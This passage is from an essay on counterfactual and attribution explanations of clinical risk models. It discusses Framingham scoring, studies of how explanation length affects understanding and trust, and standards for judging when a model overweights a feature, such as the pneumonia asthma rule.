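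The fact that age supplies 11 of 15 points is not a flaw in the model, though someone who learned of it might suspect one. Wald, Simmonds and Morris (2011), in *Screening for Future Cardiovascular Disease Using Age Alone*, examined how much a screening programme would lose if it used only age. They simulated 500,000 people with the ages and risk factors of the population of England and Wales, and used the Framingham equations to determine who would have a first heart attack or stroke within ten years.

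Offering treatment to everyone aged 55 or over caught 86% of first cardiovascular events, but also flagged 24% of the people who would not have one. A Framingham assessment every five years, set to catch the same 86%, flagged 21% of that group. Leaving out people under 40, whom both methods almost always classify as healthy, widened the gap. With that younger group excluded, age alone scored 0.79 and five-yearly Framingham screening 0.83 on a standard measure of how well a test separates people who will have an event from those who won't, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

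A simulation that uses the Framingham equations to generate heart attacks cannot show that those equations give age the right weight. Wald and colleagues therefore repeated the age-only analysis using the recorded incidence of cardiovascular disease in England and Wales, and the results were nearly identical. The score's heavy reliance on age is medically justified, so age is not an overweighted feature, meaning one that a model relies on more than some stated standard justifies. The man of 64 could not tell from a sentence about his blood pressure whether the model relied on age properly, too much or not at all.

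### The features that have to stay the same

The explanation "If your blood pressure had been 139, your risk would have been moderate" assumes that everything else had stayed the same. That assumption is harmless in a statement about the past, but patients are likely to read the explanation as advice, and other risk factors may change in the time it takes to follow it.

Suppose the man of 64 makes the change the explanation described and lowers his blood pressure to 139 through diet and exercise. He now has 14 points and moderate risk. When he turns 65, his age, which the explanation left out, adds 12 points instead of 11, and he is back at 15 points and high risk.

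The next table shows his total for each combination of age and untreated blood pressure, with his cholesterol and HDL unchanged. His risk is high at 15 points or more.

| Systolic pressure | 60–64 | 65–69 | 70–74 | 75 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140–159 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 19 |
| 130–139 | 14 | 15 | 17 | 18 |
| 120–129 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 17 |
| Under 120 | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

The smallest change lasts until he is 65. Changing his pressure to 120 to 129 would last until he is 70, and changing it to below 120 would last until he is 75. All three explanations change a single feature, so a more durable explanation can be just as sparse. But it requires a larger change, which a search for the nearest counterfactual is designed to avoid.

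Virgolin and Fracaros (2022), in *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, analyse this weakness in general terms. They divide the features into those that the explanation requires a person to change and those that it requires, usually implicitly, to stay the same. A setback in a feature to be changed can always be repaired in principle. If the man's blood pressure rises from 139 to 142, he can lower it again by the same means. A shift in a feature to be kept may make the planned result permanently unreachable. His birthday does this, because he can't become 64 again. He can still reach moderate risk another way, for example by lowering his cholesterol by one band, but he needs a new explanation to learn this.

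They tested the idea on five data sets about credit, income, house prices, factory productivity and reoffending. For each feature, they specified how far its value might plausibly drift. In the reoffending data, age could rise by up to two years because of court delays. They then searched for the best counterfactual with and without a penalty for fragility. In the reoffending data, with a random forest as the model, the search without the penalty found the explanation that was robust to drift in the features it left unchanged only 8% of the time. In the house-price data, it did so 63% of the time.

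Random drift could greatly increase the effort needed to follow a fragile explanation. Including repairs, the total ranged from around five or ten times the planned effort to more than 100 times in the income data. Robust explanations required between one and seven times as much effort at the outset. The exact multiples depend on drift limits that Virgolin and Fracaros chose, and they say that experts in each field would choose better ones. But the difference between the two groups of features doesn't depend on those limits.

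Sparsity contributes directly to the problem because realistic advice changes a few features and leaves the rest to drift. De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) note in *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* that if a person could set every feature to a chosen value at a future date, nothing that happened in the meantime would matter. In their simulations, existing methods, including those designed to withstand uncertainty about a person's features, failed more often as the trend in the data grew stronger. Forecasting the trend helped, but only with a good enough model of how the features develop.

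Age needs no such model, since it rises by one year every year. A program could easily add to the man's explanation that it holds until his 65th birthday. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) say in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* that a useful recommendation must either remain valid indefinitely or have a clear expiry date.

Following the advice can also change features that the explanation didn't name. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* describes a loan applicant who hears that she needs a higher income. She moves to a better-paid job, but the lender turns her down again because the move reset her length of employment, which she didn't know it considered.

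The same problem arises with the Framingham table. Suppose the man of 64 lowers his blood pressure to 139 with tablets instead of diet. He is then scored on the row for people on medication, where 130 to 139 adds 3 points. His total rises from 15 to 16 and his estimated risk from 21.6% to 25.3%. With tablets, he would need a pressure below 120 to get under the threshold.

### A lower score and a lower risk

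The tablets have almost certainly not made him less healthy. The score adds two points for medication at every level of blood pressure because people who take it tend to be at higher risk. *Systematic examination of the PREVENT equations for cardiovascular disease risk* finds the same pattern in the newer American equations and explains that people on treatment have usually had high blood pressure for longer, or more severely, than untreated people with the same reading. It adds that the equations cannot show how one person's risk changes when treatment starts. Showing that requires randomised trials.

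*Making predictions under interventions* shows how large the error can be, using a risk model from primary care in New Zealand. Read as a guide to treatment, the model implies that blood pressure medication multiplies risk by 1.12, though the margin of error includes no effect. Other published evidence puts the figure at 0.73, a reduction of about a quarter. The model's estimates for some other changes were closer. For giving up smoking, the estimate was 0.63, against 0.73 from other sources.

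This casts doubt on one result for the 22,000 combinations, that blood pressure medication appears in 31.3% of the counterfactuals. On the men's table, starting medication never lowers the score, so for men all of these explanations must involve stopping it. They are correct about the score but could be dangerous as advice. Bezerra and colleagues nevertheless list medication among the modifiable factors, which they describe as targets for intervention.

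König and colleagues distinguish acceptance, where a change reverses the model's decision, from improvement, where it also reverses the real state of affairs. In their example, a hospital uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may be predicted not to have Covid but is just as infectious as before.

Each of the three changes open to the man of 64 alters one feature and removes one point, but they differ in the same way. Lowering blood pressure reduces risk. The case for lowering cholesterol is also good, at least for LDL. *CANHEART* cites genetic evidence that people who inherit higher LDL have more heart attacks, as one would expect if LDL causes them.

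HDL's effect on the heart is much more doubtful. In the same genetic research, people who inherited higher HDL had 0.93 times the odds of a heart attack, which is statistically indistinguishable from no effect, whereas observational studies had suggested 0.62 times. Drugs that raise HDL also failed to improve patients' outcomes in several large trials. *The Role of High-Density Lipoprotein Cholesterol in 2022* reports a later analysis that estimated a modest protective effect, 0.95 times the odds of coronary disease for every extra 16 mg/dL, but this estimate is also compatible with no effect. An explanation that the man needed an HDL of 50 instead of 47 is as short as the one about his blood pressure and describes the score just as accurately, but raising his HDL might do nothing for his heart.

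A designer could prevent the worst advice, that a patient stop taking tablets, by locking medication along with age. But the counterfactuals would then never show that the score adds two points for taking tablets, which the man needs to know when his blood pressure falls and his score goes up.

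## Whether short explanations win the trust of people without machine-learning expertise

Short explanations leave a lot out, as the Framingham examples show. Designers accept this partly because they expect people without machine-learning expertise to trust a model more when its explanations are short. The argument behind that expectation goes roughly like this:

1. People can hold only a few items in mind at once.
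2. So they understand a short explanation better than a long one.
3. People trust a model more when they understand its explanations.
4. It is good for people to trust the model more.

If all four claims are true, designers have a good reason to keep explanations short. Testing the claims requires measuring several easily confused outcomes separately. For example, the 64-year-old man reads that a blood pressure of 139 would have put him at moderate risk. A researcher could measure his understanding by asking him to predict the result for a new case, such as himself at 65 with a pressure of 139. He might feel that he understands the explanation and still get this wrong, because at 65 he would be back at high risk. His satisfaction is how good he finds the explanation, and his stated trust is how much he says he trusts the score. Warranted trust rises when the model is right and falls when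 it is wrong, so measuring it requires including cases in which the model is wrong.

### How many changes count as few

The claim about memory is the least controversial of the four, but it doesn't settle how short an explanation should be. Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021) reviewed 100 methods for generating counterfactuals in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*. Researchers generally agreed that good counterfactuals are sparse, but they relied on intuition, sometimes with a passing reference to psychological research on memory. Most didn't specify how many changes a counterfactual should contain. The few who did gave recommendations ranging from one or two changes to between eight and thirty.

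No single memory limit could justify both ends of that range. Sun and colleagues cite an estimate of about seven items, which is a reason to avoid an explanation with thirty changes but not a reason to prefer one change to four. The estimate also concerns what people can keep in mind unaided, whereas a patient can reread an explanation on a screen or printout. The limit probably matters more when a doctor reads the explanation aloud. It may also matter for the sufficient-feature explanations of the Framingham score, most of which needed five or more features.

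Keane and colleagues reviewed 100 counterfactual methods and found that researchers had tested only 21 on users and compared only 7 with another method in a user study. They add that the studies showing a general benefit from counterfactuals all used explanations with a single change. Those studies therefore can't show whether explanations with two or three changes would have worked better.

### Whether people prefer a single change

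A group at the University of Ulm ran the first direct tests of explanation length. According to Keane and colleagues, people in these tests rated counterfactuals with two or three changes much higher than those with one. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, describe what appears to be the same research but put the preferred number at three or four.

The abstracts of the original papers don't resolve the difference. *Evaluating Explainable Artifical Intelligence* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020) asked 164 participants to evaluate explanations from several methods and found that concreteness, coherence and relevance were decisive. *Fostering Human Agency* (Förster, Klier and colleagues, 2020) proposes a process for designing explanation systems that support appropriate trust. Neither abstract gives a preferred number of changes. Both later accounts say that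 people wanted more than one change, but it would be unwise to rely on anything more exact.

The group's next experiment also favoured longer explanations, though weakly. In *Capturing Users' Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues compared two ways of explaining a model that sorts German houses into price ranges. Their own method looked for realistic houses and changed a median of six features. The benchmark, which they adapted from the method of Wachter and colleagues, changed a median of three. The researchers showed 46 students pairs of houses from different price ranges and asked whether the houses differed in exactly the features that explained the price, and whether they differed in too many features.

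On each question, the method that made more changes scored higher in 63% of the comparisons. The students tended to think that its explanations changed too much but accounted for the price better. Both results met only a loose standard of statistical significance (p < 0.1). The students also found this method's houses more realistic, so they may have liked its explanations for their realism rather than their length.

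The two are hard to separate in practice. In one example, a house built in 1958 moves from the €200,000–350,000 range to the €600,000–800,000 range when it gains seven square metres, floor heating, two parking spaces and a better state of repair. People may find such a jump easier to believe when several things change at once.

### Whether short explanations are easier to understand

In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations* (early 2024), Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues varied the length of explanations directly. They asked 280 people to rate explanations of a credit model's predictions, each naming one, two or three features. Some participants saw counterfactuals, while others saw plain statements of the form "Because X, the prediction is P" or a more complicated form that began with "even if".

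| Features named | Rated understandable | Rated detailed enough |
|---|---|---|
| One | Under 75% | About 35% |
| Two | Over 80% | About 50% |
| Three | Slightly less than for two | About 60% |

People found the one-feature explanations the hardest to understand, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. For counterfactuals alone, however, understandability ratings barely changed with length. Plain statements became easier to understand with each added feature, while the "even if" explanations became harder.

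The percentages are hard to reconcile. The average for two features is above 80%, but when Liedeker and colleagues break the ratings down by type and length, the most understandable combinations reach only about 75%. The direction of the differences is probably more reliable than their size. No explanation named more than three features, so the experiment can't show at what point extra length starts to hurt.

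These ratings also measure only whether people feel they understand. In *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions*, VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues tested what people had learned. They gave 252 laypeople explanations of rejected loan applications, followed by twelve questions about the model's decisions. Some participants saw counterfactuals with one exact value for each feature, such as an income of $1,000. Others saw ranges within which the model would approve the loan, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. Those who saw ranges answered more accurately, felt they understood more and were more confident.

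VanNostrand and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bove and colleagues, in which people understood a loan model better after seeing several counterfactuals than after seeing one. In both experiments, people learned more from explanations that contained more information. But a range can add information without adding features, so the result for ranges isn't evidence against sparsity itself. The loan model in the first experiment also had only four features, so its explanations could not be very long.

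There is also some evidence in favor of shorter explanations. Liedeker and colleagues cite work by Huysmans and others in which people answered less accurately and less confidently when they worked from larger representations of a model. In *Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents*, Winikoff (2026) studied explanations of software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. He found some evidence that people preferred answers about why an agent did one thing and not another, and that such answers raised trust and perceived understanding. He also found that giving a full explanation was worse than giving none in some situations.

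Warren and colleagues describe an experiment that may help to reconcile these results. As the researchers made a system's rules more complex, people took longer and found the task harder, but their accuracy hardly changed. As explanations get longer, they may therefore take more effort to follow before people start to understand them less. A doctor with ten minutes for each patient has reason to care about that effort. But most of the Framingham counterfactuals involve one to three changes, and in that range there is little sign that people understand the shortest explanation best.

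### Mushrooms, obesity and heart disease

If people reliably preferred short counterfactuals, the number of changes should help predict their ratings. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, with 167 participants and 85 counterfactuals. The counterfactuals came from three models, which predicted whether a mushroom was poisonous, which of seven weight categories a person belonged to, and whether a patient had heart disease.

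Each participant rated twelve explanations for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The researchers averaged the five ratings into a quality score and calculated its correlation with the number of changed features and with six other automatic measures. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

Across all 85 explanations, the correlation between the number of changes and the quality score was between −0.1 and 0.1, but the pattern differed between data sets. For mushrooms, explanations with more changes had lower scores for detail, satisfaction and overall quality, and the correlations for the number of changes and several related measures ran from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, most correlations were positive. Liedeker and colleagues single out completeness there, which is the share of the model's five most important features,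 weighted by their SHAP scores, that the counterfactual changes. They do not single out the number of changes. For heart disease, they found no significant correlation.

The researchers conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms, and more comprehensive explanations for obesity. But on the printed scale, 1 means "definitely yes" and 4 means "definitely no", so a lower number is a better rating. The researchers don't mention reversing the scale before calculating the correlations. If they didn't, both conclusions are backwards.

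| Data set | Explanations | Reported pattern | If high scores are good | If low scores are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 30 | More changes, lower scores | People preferred fewer changes | People preferred more changes |
| Obesity | 30 | More complete, higher scores | People preferred completeness | People preferred less completeness |
| Heart disease | 25 | Nothing significant | No preference found | No preference found |

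The published averages, 1.87 for understandability and 2.18 for satisfaction, look like unreversed ratings, where 1 is the best score. Read that way, they mean people found the explanations fairly understandable and slightly less satisfying, which fits the 2024 experiment. If 4 were the best score, most people would have found the explanations hard to understand, which seems unlikely because the researchers chose them to suit laypeople.

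But one correlation suggests that the researchers did reverse the scale at some point. Across all the explanations, quality scores rose with the "trust score", with a correlation of 0.31. The trust score measures how much closer the counterfactual case is to real cases in its new category than to cases in any other, not how much people trust the explanation. If the ratings were unreversed, people gave worse ratings to the more typical cases, which would be odd. So the direction of the mushroom result remains uncertain.

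The overall correlation would stay near zero if the scale were reversed, because only its sign would change. But it may be near zero partly because the data sets cancel one another out, so it doesn't show that length never matters. The heart disease data set is the closest of the three to the Framingham examples, but it had only 25 explanations. With so few, the researchers could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more, and could easily have missed a moderate preference for shorter or longer explanations.

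It is also unclear how many participants were non-experts. They rated their experience of machine learning 2.67 on average, on a scale from 1 (none) to 4 (extensive). In the 2024 experiment the average was 2.92.

### What people find satisfying

In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) had 206 people rate 30 counterfactuals for overall satisfaction and seven other qualities, to see which qualities go with satisfaction. They excluded ten participants who failed checks on attention and response quality. In one explanation, a 31-year-old divorced woman with a high-school education who worked 20 hours a week needed a bachelor's degree to earn above the average.

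Feasibility and trust predicted satisfaction best. With the other ratings held constant, an extra point for either on a six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 more points of satisfaction, compared with 0.17 for completeness. Trust here meant believing that the suggested changes would produce the promised result, so the rating measured trust in the advice rather than in the model.

Higher understandability ratings went with slightly lower satisfaction when the other ratings were held constant. This is only weak evidence against the claim that understanding leads to trust, because participants were asked whether they understood the phrasing, mainly to identify those with poor English.

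Participants rated complexity from −2 for too simple to +2 for too complex. Complexity had little weight in the statistical model, and Domnich and colleagues infer that extra detail need not reduce satisfaction. But a linear model is poorly suited to a scale whose best value is in the middle, because dissatisfaction at one end offsets dissatisfaction at the other. The raw ratings are more informative, since satisfied people mostly rated complexity close to 0 and dissatisfied people more often chose the extremes. An explanation can therefore be too short for people's taste as well as too long. Domnich and colleagues also cite Zemla and others, who found that people preferred explanations of everyday events that combined several causes to those that named one.

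The same people gave all these ratings in the same sitting, so those who liked an explanation overall may have scored it higher on every measure. If feasibility does drive satisfaction, though, designers who want satisfied users have a reason to keep age fixed in explanations, even when the model relies on it heavily.

### What clinicians prefer

Nurses and doctors may know little about machine learning, but they can judge whether the features in an explanation make medical sense. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 nurses and physicians from two American academic health systems. The model used 55 features to estimate the risk that a hospital patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, the clinicians saw an attribution chart, a counterfactual and a rule. The rule listed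 conditions that were enough to keep the predicted risk high, much like a sufficient-feature explanation.

When asked about length, 30 of the 39 (76.9%) wanted an attribution chart with only the few most important features. For rules, 32 of 38 (84.2%) wanted a short list of the main conditions rather than the full list. The preference for a shorter chart is limited support for short explanations, because the full chart would have had to cover 55 features, and a doctor who doesn't want to read 55 scores may still want six. Brown and colleagues did not ask about the length of counterfactuals.

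The clinicians rated how far they agreed that each explanation had increased their trust in the model's predictions, on a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement).

| Explanation | Features or conditions shown | Increased trust, asked after each explanation | Increased trust, asked at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 5–7 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Counterfactual | 3–5 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
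| Rule | 2–6 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Attributions usually showed the most features and raised stated trust the most. In their case-by-case answers, clinicians also rated attributions the easiest to understand, with an average of 0.88 compared with 0.67 for counterfactuals. After adjustment for differences between participants and cases, trust in those answers was 0.17 points higher for attributions than for counterfactuals, a statistically significant difference. In the final questionnaire, the adjusted difference was 0.24 points, which fell just short of significance (p = 0.059).

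Brown and colleagues did not randomise length, so these results don't show that clinicians trust longer explanations more. The explanations also differed in type and appearance. By design, each attribution chart included every feature in the other two explanations for the same patient. The clinicians may have liked the attribution scores, the layout or the extra features. To separate these possible reasons, researchers would have to show clinicians the same type of explanation at different lengths.

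A single format may not suit everyone. Eighteen of the 39 clinicians wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals. Physicians rated explanations as more important after using them, while nurses' ratings did not change. Brown and colleagues suggest that physicians use explanations to reason about diagnosis and treatment, whereas nurses more often follow set protocols. They cite earlier research by Barda and colleagues in which physicians wanted insight into a patient's condition and nurses wanted information they could act on. A short counterfactual about a treatable feature might therefore give a nurse enough information but not a physician.

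### A cancer risk tool with the length held constant

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) kept the number of features constant and varied other aspects of the explanation. The study used QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer, and covered only gastro-oesophageal cancer. Every explanation showed the six most important of the 15 features the algorithm uses for this cancer. The participants, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students, read about fictitious patients.

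All the participants saw SHAP charts and the results of a simpler method, Occlusion-1, which measures how the risk changes when one feature is set to a healthy baseline value and the others stay the same. Half saw the Occlusion-1 results as charts and half as text.

Members of the public rated their own understanding at 6.55 out of 10 for the text, 5.62 for the SHAP charts and 5.49 for the Occlusion-1 charts. They also trusted the text more than the SHAP charts (5.41 versus 4.82). The medical students also felt that they understood the text better than the SHAP charts, but the Occlusion-1 charts were the only format they clearly trusted more than the SHAP charts.

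Rago and colleagues then asked people to choose, from four descriptions, the correct meaning of the percentages in an explanation. Members of the public did not reliably beat chance for either method. The students reliably beat chance only for Occlusion-1, and neither group did clearly better with one method than the other. The text had raised the public's trust and made people feel that they understood more, but there was no sign that they did.

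In one example, a 65-year-old heavy smoker with trouble swallowing, indigestion and loss of appetite had an estimated risk of 31.9%. In her Occlusion-1 explanation, difficulty swallowing raised the risk by 30.8 percentage points, age by 28.7, indigestion by 22.1, smoking by 17.7 and loss of appetite by 11.3. Each figure is the amount by which the risk would fall if that factor alone were different. One of the wrong descriptions was that each figure is the feature's portion of the risk, but the five figures add up to about 111 points, more than three times the whole risk. The total is so high because the factors strengthen one another, so removing one also removes part of the effect of the rest.

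Six features are within the usual estimate of what people can hold in mind, so memory overload probably doesn't explain the poor results. People could read each line but didn't know what its number meant. Cutting the list to two lines wouldn't have fixed that, and would have made it harder to notice that the numbers don't add up.

### Trust without better understanding

In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, trust also did not match measured understanding. They told 127 participants about an app that predicted whether drivers were over the legal alcohol limit. Some participants saw counterfactuals, such as that Mary, who weighed 75kg, would have been under the limit if she had weighed 80kg. Others saw causal explanations, such as that John was over the limit because he drank five units, and the rest saw only a description of the result. All participants then predicted the app's decisions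 about new people without help.

People who saw counterfactual explanations predicted more accurately than those who saw only descriptions, but no more accurately than those who saw causal explanations. Yet they were more satisfied with their explanations, and trusted them more, than people who saw causal ones. Counterfactual and causal explanations both highlighted a single feature, so neither better understanding nor a difference in sparsity can account for the extra trust.

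Trust and understanding sometimes go together. In the loan experiment by VanNostrand and colleagues, people who felt they understood the model, or were confident in their answers, tended to answer more accurately. So understanding may contribute to trust in some settings, but a rise in trust is poor evidence that understanding has improved.

More trust isn't always good. van der Waa, Nieuwburg and Cremers (2021) tested explanations for a simulated app that advised people with diabetes on insulin doses. Warren and colleagues report that people who received rules contrasting one decision with another felt they understood the app better than people who received no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong. Keane and colleagues also cite research by Lakkaraju and Bastani, who found that explanations could mislead people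 into trusting a model more by leaving out sensitive features such as race and gender.

It is therefore good for people to trust the model more only if that trust is warranted, and ratings of trust can't show whether it is. The ratings also may not predict what clinicians do. Rago and colleagues cite a study by Nagendran and others that found no correlation between how well people said they understood explanations and how much the explanations affected their behaviour.

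The survey by Brown and colleagues could not have detected warranted trust either. They took patients the model had ranked in the top 5% for risk, altered some measurements to raise the risk further, and had an expert clinician confirm that the cases were realistic and looked high-risk. Every warning was therefore reasonable, so a clinician who would believe any warning could have given the same answers as one who would recognise a false alarm.

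## What it means for a model to overweight a feature, and which explanations show it

A clinician needs a reason to doubt the model in order to recognise a false alarm. One good reason is that the model overweights a feature, meaning that it relies on the feature more than a stated standard justifies. People who disagree about whether a model overweights a feature often have different standards in mind.

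Overweighting is easiest to define for a model that adds up weighted features. Let w be the weight the model gives a feature, and s the weight it should have according to the standard. The model overweights the feature if w has the same sign as s but is further from zero, or if w has the opposite sign. An explanation can report w, or something close to it, but the reader has to supply s because it isn't in the model.

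### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of dying, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. On one data set they had an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The researchers still decided that the networks were too risky to use on patients.

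They decided this because another kind of model, which produced readable rules, had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because doctors usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment more than made up for the risk from asthma. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatics the care that kept their death rate low.

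The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma feature and retraining, but they worried more about similar patterns they couldn't see. For example, pregnant women might also have received extra care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowered risk. So they chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could find that weight and change it by hand.

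### Prediction, causation and norms

Whether the pneumonia models overweighted asthma depends on the standard. Three are common in medicine.

The first is predictive value, where s is the weight that gives the most accurate predictions for new patients. By this standard the models were right about asthma, provided that new asthmatic patients would also go to intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* says asthmatics have less risk "only if we treat them quickly and aggressively". In the slides *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the unrepaired model doesn't count as correct for decisions about treatment, but it does for an insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die given the care they actually get.

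One way to test a feature's predictive value is to retrain the model without it and measure the loss in accuracy. *Explainable Machine Learning for Head and Neck Cancer Risk Stratification* reports this test on four diagnosis codes that might have reflected a cancer doctors were already investigating, including codes for a lump and difficulty swallowing. Without the four codes, the best model's C-index, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, fell from 0.916 to 0.882. The codes carried predictive information, but the test can't show whether that information would exist for a patient whose cancer nobody suspects yet.

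A model's measured accuracy can depend heavily on when its predictions are made. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses an early version of the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its AUROC was 0.62 for all predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, but 0.47, no better than guessing, without those made after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment. The model may therefore have drawn much of its accuracy from the doctors' own suspicions, although leaving out later predictions also changes which patients and moments count. In a similar test, an updated version's AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.82–0.92 to 0.80–0.90.

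The second standard is causal effect, where s is how much a patient's risk would change if someone changed the feature. Asthma fails this standard because asthmatics with pneumonia are at much higher risk if they don't go to hospital. The Framingham score's extra points for blood pressure tablets also fail it, although they are reasonable for prediction. Fitted weights are generally a poor guide to causes. Markus, Kors and colleagues report in *Trade-offs in the design of explainable prediction models for health care* that such models were unstable in which variables they included and in whether those variables raised or lowered risk.

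The third standard is what clinical practice, ethics or law allows. Under this standard, s may be zero even if the feature predicts the outcome well. The standard is relevant to REACH VET, a US Department of Veterans Affairs model that selects the patients at highest risk of suicide for extra help. *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), a Fuller Project investigation published by The Markup, examined documents about the model's 61 variables and found that it gave preference to veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but to no group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report when the department asks them.

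The department's director of suicide prevention defended the model on predictive grounds, saying that being a man, especially a white man, predicted suicide better than the clinical factors known to affect women, and that sexual trauma was not among the strongest predictors. Some critics doubted the statistics, a disagreement that more statistics might settle. Others objected to overlooking women at risk, whatever the statistics showed.

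According to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025), the department then launched a new version that dropped race and ethnicity and added military sexual trauma and partner violence. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes the new version as better at identifying cases and equitable across demographic groups. But the new version has 650 predictors, and the department changed much else at the same time, so these results don't show whether dropping race reduced accuracy, or by how much.

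| Feature | Predictive value | Causal effect | Norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma in the pneumonia models | Justified while asthmatics get intensive care | Overweighted | Overweighted if the model decides who goes home |
| Blood pressure tablets in the Framingham score | Justified | Overweighted | Acceptable in a risk estimate, but not as a reason to stop the tablets |
| Being a white man in the first REACH VET | Justified, according to the department | Not established | Disputed; the department later dropped race |

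By contrast, the evidence on screening gave no such reason to object to the Framingham score's heavy reliance on age, at least by the predictive standard.

### What each kind of explanation would have shown about asthma

Suppose a hospital uses a program that recommends admitting pneumonia patients whose predicted risk of dying is 8% or more. The predictions come from an additive model, invented for this example, in which asthma lowers the predicted risk by 2 percentage points and breathing more than 30 times a minute raises it by 1.5. A 45-year-old woman with asthma takes 26 breaths a minute and has a predicted risk of 7%, so the program recommends sending her home.

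At least two counterfactuals for her change only one feature. Without asthma, her predicted risk would have been 9%, and at 31 breaths a minute it would have been 8.5%. Most doctors would be alarmed to read, "If you had not had asthma, the program would have recommended admission," but the same sentence about her breathing rate would sound like ordinary medicine.

Many methods would pick the sentence about breathing. A designer might well prevent the method from changing asthma, because the patient can't change it. Even if the method could change asthma, the default scaling in DiCE would favour five extra breaths a minute over a change to a yes-or-no feature. And if her predicted risk had been 5%, removing her asthma would have raised it only to 7%, too little to reverse the decision. So sparse counterfactuals could have exposed the asthma rule only for some patients and some settings of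 the method.

A full attribution would have included asthma for every patient. If one in ten patients has asthma, the formula for additive models gives asthma a score of −2 × (1 − 0.1), or −1.8 points, for this woman. For a patient without asthma, the score is −2 × (0 − 0.1), or +0.2, which few doctors would notice. To see how the model treats asthma, they would have to notice the minus sign on an asthmatic patient's chart.

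Shortening the list could hide even that. In a separate study of hospital readmission, Caruana and colleagues displayed the six terms, out of more than 4,000, that raised each patient's predicted risk the most. Such a list would leave out asthma for this woman because asthma lowers her predicted risk. A list sorted by the absolute size of each term's contribution would probably include it.

Caruana and colleagues tried a pneumonia model that doctors can read as a whole. It adds up 56 terms, 46 for single features and ten for pairs of features, and displays each as a graph. It predicted better than logistic regression on the same data, with an AUROC of 0.857 compared with 0.843.

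The asthma graph immediately showed the lower risk. The graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also showed lower risk, which the researchers in the 1990s had not recognised as a problem. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, and wanted to investigate before removing or redrawing the graphs. They found these patterns by reading the whole model, so they didn't first need to come across a patient whose case revealed them.

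But the graphs showed only how much the model relied on each feature, not whether it relied on it too much. The graph for cancer also showed a large effect, which Caruana and colleagues accepted because cancer plausibly makes pneumonia more deadly. A reader needed some medical knowledge to see that asthma was different. Reading every graph was also practical only because the model was fairly small. For the larger readmission model, they examined the predictions for three patients instead.

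They also warn against reading the graphs as causal. If someone adds or removes a feature and retrains the model, the graphs for correlated features change too. For example, removing asthma and retraining might shift some of its effect to chronic lung disease. Editing the asthma graph directly leaves the other graphs unchanged.

### Longer lists that exposed a problem

Two recent studies show how a fuller list of features can reveal a model's unwanted reliance on a feature. In the first, *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used data on 180,640 patients to train models to predict which patients would die in hospital. The models were given only the diagnosis codes from the same hospital stay. They reached an AUROC of about 0.97, better than published models that also used the rest of the patients' records.

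The ranked features explained this success. The most important included codes for do-not-resuscitate status, palliative care, cardiac arrest and brain death. Hospitals finalise these codes only after the patient has left or died, so a doctor couldn't have used them to predict anything during the stay. The models should not have relied on them, by the standard of predictive value at the time of use.

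A sparse counterfactual could have exposed the worst of this. In the logistic regression, the palliative care code multiplied the predicted odds of death by 98, enough to raise a patient's predicted risk from 2% to about 67%. If the threshold were 50%, removing that code alone would have reversed such a patient's prediction. When a model relies this heavily on a yes-or-no feature, even a one-line explanation may include it, unless the designer has prevented counterfactuals from changing it.

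Other unwanted features were harder to find. In one model, the code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important feature, so a list of the top five or ten would not have included it. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that staff may record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, in which case the code would signal a low risk of death.

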